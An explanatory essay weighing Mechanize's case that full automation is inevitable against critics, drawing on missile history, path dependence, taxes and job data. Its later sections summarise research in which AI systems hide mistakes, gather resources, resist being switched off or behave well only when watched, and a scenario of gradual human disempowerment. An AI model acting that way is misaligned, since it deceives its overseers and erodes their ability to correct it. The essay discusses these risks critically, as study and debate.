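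Many people also think that responsibility does not depend only on whether an act changes the outcome. A hired killer is guilty of murder even if his client had another killer waiting. On this view, an engineer might be wrong to build a machine even if it would arrive anyway.

Drago accuses Mechanize of using inevitability to free people from blame. But a company that asks recruits to accelerate automation can't also tell them that their work won't affect when it arrives. Barnett and colleagues also defend automating all work by arguing that it would bring medical cures and great abundance. Recruits would need an excuse only if that argument is wrong, and inevitability would not then excuse the harm done by bringing automation about sooner.

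## Does the pressure decide where development leads, or only that it continues?

An engineer who turned down a job at Mechanize could build AI tools that help people do their work. If Barnett and colleagues are right, that choice would at most delay the automation of the same work. Their claim is about the direction of technical change, meaning which kinds of technology people improve rather than how fast they improve them. In the two-firm example, each firm had to pay for an improvement or lose sales, but the improvement could have made the machine faster, safer or able to run without an operator, depending on what would make customers change supplier.

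### Cleaning a room

Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of getting a room cleaned. An engineer could give the cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, or build a robot that does the whole job. Somebody still has to be in every room to use the tools, whereas a company with robots could clean a thousand rooms at once and employ no cleaners.

Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, at a cost of $10 a room. Tools that double the cleaner's speed cut this to $5, plus the cost of the tools. Even if the tools were free, the cleaner would have to finish 20 rooms an hour to bring the cost down to $1 a room. A robot that cleans a room for $2 earns no wage, so engineers can keep lowering its cost. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but they expect it to replace people in virtually every job in the long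 run.

Programming offers some support, since human review held back the GitHub developers' releases once AI tools wrote more of their code.

But the argument depends on the robot being reliable and costing less than a cleaner with good tools, who is harder to undercut than a cleaner with a mop. At $2 a room, the robot saves $3 compared with the cleaner who has tools. If it breaks something worth $200 in 1.5 per cent of rooms, and the cleaner never breaks anything, the saving disappears. Somebody must also accept liability for the robot. That is easy enough for a broken lamp, but a hospital that lets a machine prescribe drugs needs an insurer, and legislators may require a doctor's signature however much engineers reduce the machine's costs and errors.

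Even if machines could do every job, they might not do all of them. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most, and people may do the remaining jobs, though perhaps for very little pay.

### Who wanted accurate missiles?

The first American submarine-launched nuclear missiles, in 1960, could miss by a mile or more, while the best American missiles of the late 1980s usually landed within about a hundred metres of their targets. In *Inventing Accuracy*, his history of missile guidance, MacKenzie argues that this accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technological change.

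Halving the distance by which a warhead misses does about as much good as making it eight times as powerful if the target is a missile silo, but makes little difference if the target is a city. The American Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet silos, partly because this gave it a job that the Navy's submarines could not do. The Navy had designed its first missiles to retaliate against cities, and for years it did not press nearly as hard for accuracy. In a passage from the book posted by Beauman (2020), MacKenzie suggests that people overlook such causes because they expect grander ones, when nuclear politics is as intricate and boring to an outsider as the politics of any office.

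Airlines used related instruments but cared more about the equipment's reliability and size than about greater accuracy. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie reports that an airliner's navigation system could drift by two nautical miles an hour and still satisfy airlines. Aircraft gyroscopes could be out by about 0.01 degrees an hour, while a proposed American missile in the 1980s needed gyroscopes 100 to 1,000 times as accurate.

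Rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy thus helped decide the direction of missile development, but only because of what each service chose to compete over. A defender of the Mechanize essay could fairly reply that the rivalry affected only the timing, since the Navy eventually bought very accurate missiles too. That reply doesn't work for airliners, whose buyers had a different use for the technology and never needed that accuracy.

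### When an early lead is enough

In the 1980s the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David studied how one design can win because people adopted it first. As more people use a technology, its makers learn more about it and spend more on it, so it gets better. The table shows an invented example with two machines.

| Earlier buyers of the machine | Value of machine A | Value of machine B |
|---|---|---|
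| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 15 | 18 |
| 100 | 20 | 28 |

The first buyer chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 8. That sale improves A but not B, so the second buyer also chooses A, as does every later buyer. After a hundred sales, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 28 with the same number of buyers. The buyers ended up with the worse design even though each chose the better machine available at the time. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the merits of the designs.

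A government that foresaw this could pay people to buy B until it caught up. If nobody had yet bought A, the first buyer of B would need a payment of 2, the next 1.8, and so on, for a total of 11. If 50 people had already bought A, the total would be 126. In this example, changing direction late is possible but costs far more.

David's famous example was the QWERTY keyboard, designed in the 1870s. He argued in 1985 that typists and typewriter makers had become locked into it even though August Dvorak's layout from the 1930s was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in their 1990 article *The Fable of the Keys*. Much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a wartime Navy study in which Dvorak was probably involved. In a more careful government test in 1956, experienced QWERTY typists who got extra practice improved more than typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout.

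Liebowitz and Margolis make a good case that QWERTY is not much worse than its rival, and they doubt that markets often get stuck with a design that people know to be inferior and could profitably replace. Arthur's reasoning is still valid if early buyers improve a product enough, but their criticism means that anyone who blames path dependence for a bad technology has to show that a better one was available.

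The laser gyroscope, which uses lasers instead of a spinning wheel, prevailed over mechanical designs while its superiority was still in doubt. In the late 1970s Boeing chose it for two new airliners. Research money then moved to lasers, and the company Kearfott dropped a promising mechanical design. Some engineers still thought modern mechanical gyroscopes were just as reliable, MacKenzie reports, but even they agreed that their firms had to invest in lasers. One supporter of lasers told him that mechanical gyroscopes lacked "technology charisma". By then the industry's direction was fixed, but it is much less clear that it was fixed before Boeing's choice.

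### Taxes, wages and who gives the orders

In American machine shops after the Second World War, machines that assisted skilled workers competed with machines that replaced them. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements to repeat them. In numerical control, programmers wrote the instructions in an office. The historian David Noble found that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from machinists. MacKenzie quotes an engineer from a 1960s survey: "if the cost comparison favored labor but we were close, I would mechanize anyway."

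MacKenzie also points out that competition limits how long managers can make this kind of choice. A firm that puts control of its workers above profit will shrink unless something protects it, and he thinks military money protected the American toolmakers for a time. Japanese firms that cared less about controlling their workers later took much of the market.

Governments also influence the choice through taxes. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the American tax system taxed the return to labour at more than 25 per cent but the return to equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. Suppose a worker could do a task for $90 before tax and a machine could do it for $100. With a tax of 25 per cent on the wage and 5 per cent on the machine, the worker costs the firm $112.50 and the machine $105. The firm saves $7.50 by automating, even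 though the machine uses $10 more in resources.

Wages also influence where development leads. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing workforces, where middle-aged workers are scarcer, have adopted more industrial robots. They also want public research money to support AI that gives workers new tasks, for example by helping teachers adapt lessons to individual pupils.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation has not ended human work largely because new tasks have been created for people to do. In a 2019 paper, they estimated that automation reduced demand for American labour by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's wage bill,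 not by counting tasks, so the exact numbers are uncertain. If the estimates are roughly right, the balance between replacing workers and giving them new work changed a great deal even though competition continued throughout.

Barnett and colleagues could accept all this and still expect full automation. If the machine cost $10 instead of $100, no ordinary tax would save the worker's job. New tasks help workers only if they can do them better or more cheaply than machines, and a machine that could do any task could do the new ones as well. Taxes can decide whether a firm uses a worker or a machine when the two cost about the same, so the influence of taxes depends on how long the costs stay close.

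### Could assistants follow the path of solar power?

Drago thinks people can keep them close for a long time. He wants developers to build AI that makes a person more productive, such as a model trained on one person's knowledge and controlled by that person alone. He also favours cheap models that small businesses can run on their own computers, and powerful tools for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

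Drago's precedent is solar power, where government subsidies did what the subsidy for B would do in the example with two machines. Manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they sold more. He expects the same of assistive AI, because people who fear for their jobs will pay for tools that keep them competitive. He argues that there are more such people than firms trying to automate, so developers would get feedback from more customers and improve their products faster.

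But progress in solar panels does little for coal plants, while an AI assistant and an AI that replaces its user may run on the same model. If a company improves the model to help accountants, it may also improve the product that replaces them. Drago's plan therefore depends on the parts the two products do not share, such as a person's private knowledge and the tools for working alongside a machine. Solar panels also need no one to operate them, so their success is no evidence that products can compete while keeping people in the work.

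Drago concedes that firms may earn more from each job they automate than a developer earns from each person it assists. He worries that the market for assistants will shrink if many people lose their incomes, so he wants developers to start now. The example supports starting early, since the subsidy for B was far smaller before A had its lead. He admits that his proposal, like full automation, is extremely speculative.

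### Are employers buying assistants or replacements?

So far, employers are buying both machines that assist workers and machines that replace them. In a 2025 study of 5,172 customer-support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI that suggested replies helped the agents who had it resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most. The AI assisted these workers, but an employer with a fixed number of calls could use the extra speed to employ fewer people.

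The Swedish payments company Klarna tried to automate more of the work. In 2024 it announced that its AI was doing the work of 700 agents, but in 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. A person can be preferable to a much cheaper machine that isn't reliable enough, as in the room with the broken lamp.

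In Anthropic's first report on how people use its Claude models, published in February 2025, people worked through a task with the model in 57 per cent of conversations and handed the task over in 43 per cent. By August the two were about equal, and in November working together was again more common, at 52 per cent to 45. But in the company's September 2025 report, businesses that had connected Claude to their own software handed over the task in 77 per cent of cases. Anthropic counted only its own customers, and handing over a task does not necessarily eliminate a job. Still, the gap suggests that businesses delegate more than individuals do once they have built AI into their systems.

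Evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. The losses were mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. The researchers adjusted for problems at particular firms, but other causes, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, are hard to rule out completely.

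Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, also in 2025, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and linked their answers to official records. They found no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. In a survey published in February 2026, more than 80 per cent of almost 6,000 executives in four countries said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three.

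These findings are compatible, because young workers in a few occupations can lose ground while total employment hardly changes. They do little to settle the argument, since Barnett and colleagues predict that AI will mostly assist people at first. A more informative test would be to follow the jobs in which machines have already become reliable and see whether employers keep people in them.

### Giving up control one task at a time

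Two papers consider the case in which employers, governments and armed forces do not keep them. In his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions for evolution: individuals differ, later generations inherit the differences, and some individuals leave more copies than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly.

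Butler had already described people selecting machines in this way. Hendrycks predicts that companies and armies letting AI act with little supervision will be faster and cheaper than those that check every decision, so rivals will have to follow. He argues that selection under these conditions will tend to favour AI systems that behave selfishly. A system that hides its mistakes, gathers resources or makes itself hard to switch off may outlast one that doesn't, as long as the people choosing between them fail to notice or are under too much competitive pressure to reject it.

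In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe a similar outcome that doesn't require selfish machines. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore exert influence by refusing to work, buy, pay taxes or fight, as well as by voting.

This influence could shrink step by step. For example, a bank might let an AI approve loans in a minute, while its rivals' committees take a week. The bank wins customers, so the rivals dismiss their committees. Regulators can no longer follow the loans without AI of their own. As more firms do the same, wages fall as a share of income, and the government comes to depend on taxes from automated companies rather than workers. It then has more reason to listen to the companies, which use AI to lobby for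 rules that suit them. If machines also write most of what people read, voters may stop objecting. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, so people could lose control without anyone deciding that they should. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and, in the worst case, leave people unable to get what they need to live.

### Can people change what gets selected?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that Hendrycks's comparison fits wild animals better than tame ones. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing the docile ones, and people who buy AI also have reasons to prefer systems that obey. So even fierce competition between developers doesn't necessarily favour selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous.

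This objection is strong when people can see what they are selecting. A breeder soon learns which dogs bite, but an AI might behave well only when somebody is checking. People have also bred dogs with faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe, because buyers liked the look. Selection gives people more of what they reward, which may differ from what they would want if they knew the consequences.

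People can also change the rewards. Governments could make firms pay for the harm their AI does, or require a person to approve certain decisions. If the law applied to every bank, none would lose customers by keeping a loan committee. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny this, but they point out that people would be relying on influence they are losing. Laws are also harder to apply to foreign rivals, so it is again difficult to bind everyone.

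Another objection is that someone would still own the machines. If AI systems do what their owners want, the result would be extreme inequality, with a few very powerful people, rather than the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that an owner who often overrules the machines will lose to one who doesn't. This answer is persuasive about running a business but weaker about spending the profits, because an owner can leave every business decision to an AI and still choose what to do with the money, at least while a government protects their property.

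Barnett and colleagues think full automation would be good for people in general. They cite abundance and medical cures, and suggest it might even let people eliminate chronic pain. In another Mechanize post, quoted by Drago, the company argues that most people would share in the wealth, since rich countries already tax the rich and fund large social programmes, even though the rich would presumably prefer not to pay.

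Drago replies with Barnett's own estimates. Earlier in 2025 Barnett gave about a one in three chance that wages would fall too low to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People would then depend on investments, charity or the state. Barnett conceded that they might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and that the change could then be bad for them. Drago compares such a future to countries that live on oil, where governments often neglect their citizens because they do not need their labour. Norway has shared its oil money widely, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. That suggests a country would do better to secure its citizens' share before it stops needing their labour.

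The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts more of the Mechanize argument than Drago does. keller believes that the way a society produces things largely shapes how it lives, and so doubts that citizens will fare well once governments no longer need their work. But keller thinks that how a change happens matters even if the outcome is likely. Britain was bound to lose its empire, yet Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. keller expects automation to save many lives, through self-driving cars for example, and does not want the United States to stop AI development on its own. However, a company that hastens full automation leaves people less time to prepare for it, and keller thinks Barnett and colleagues owe readers a much fuller argument that this is worth the risk.
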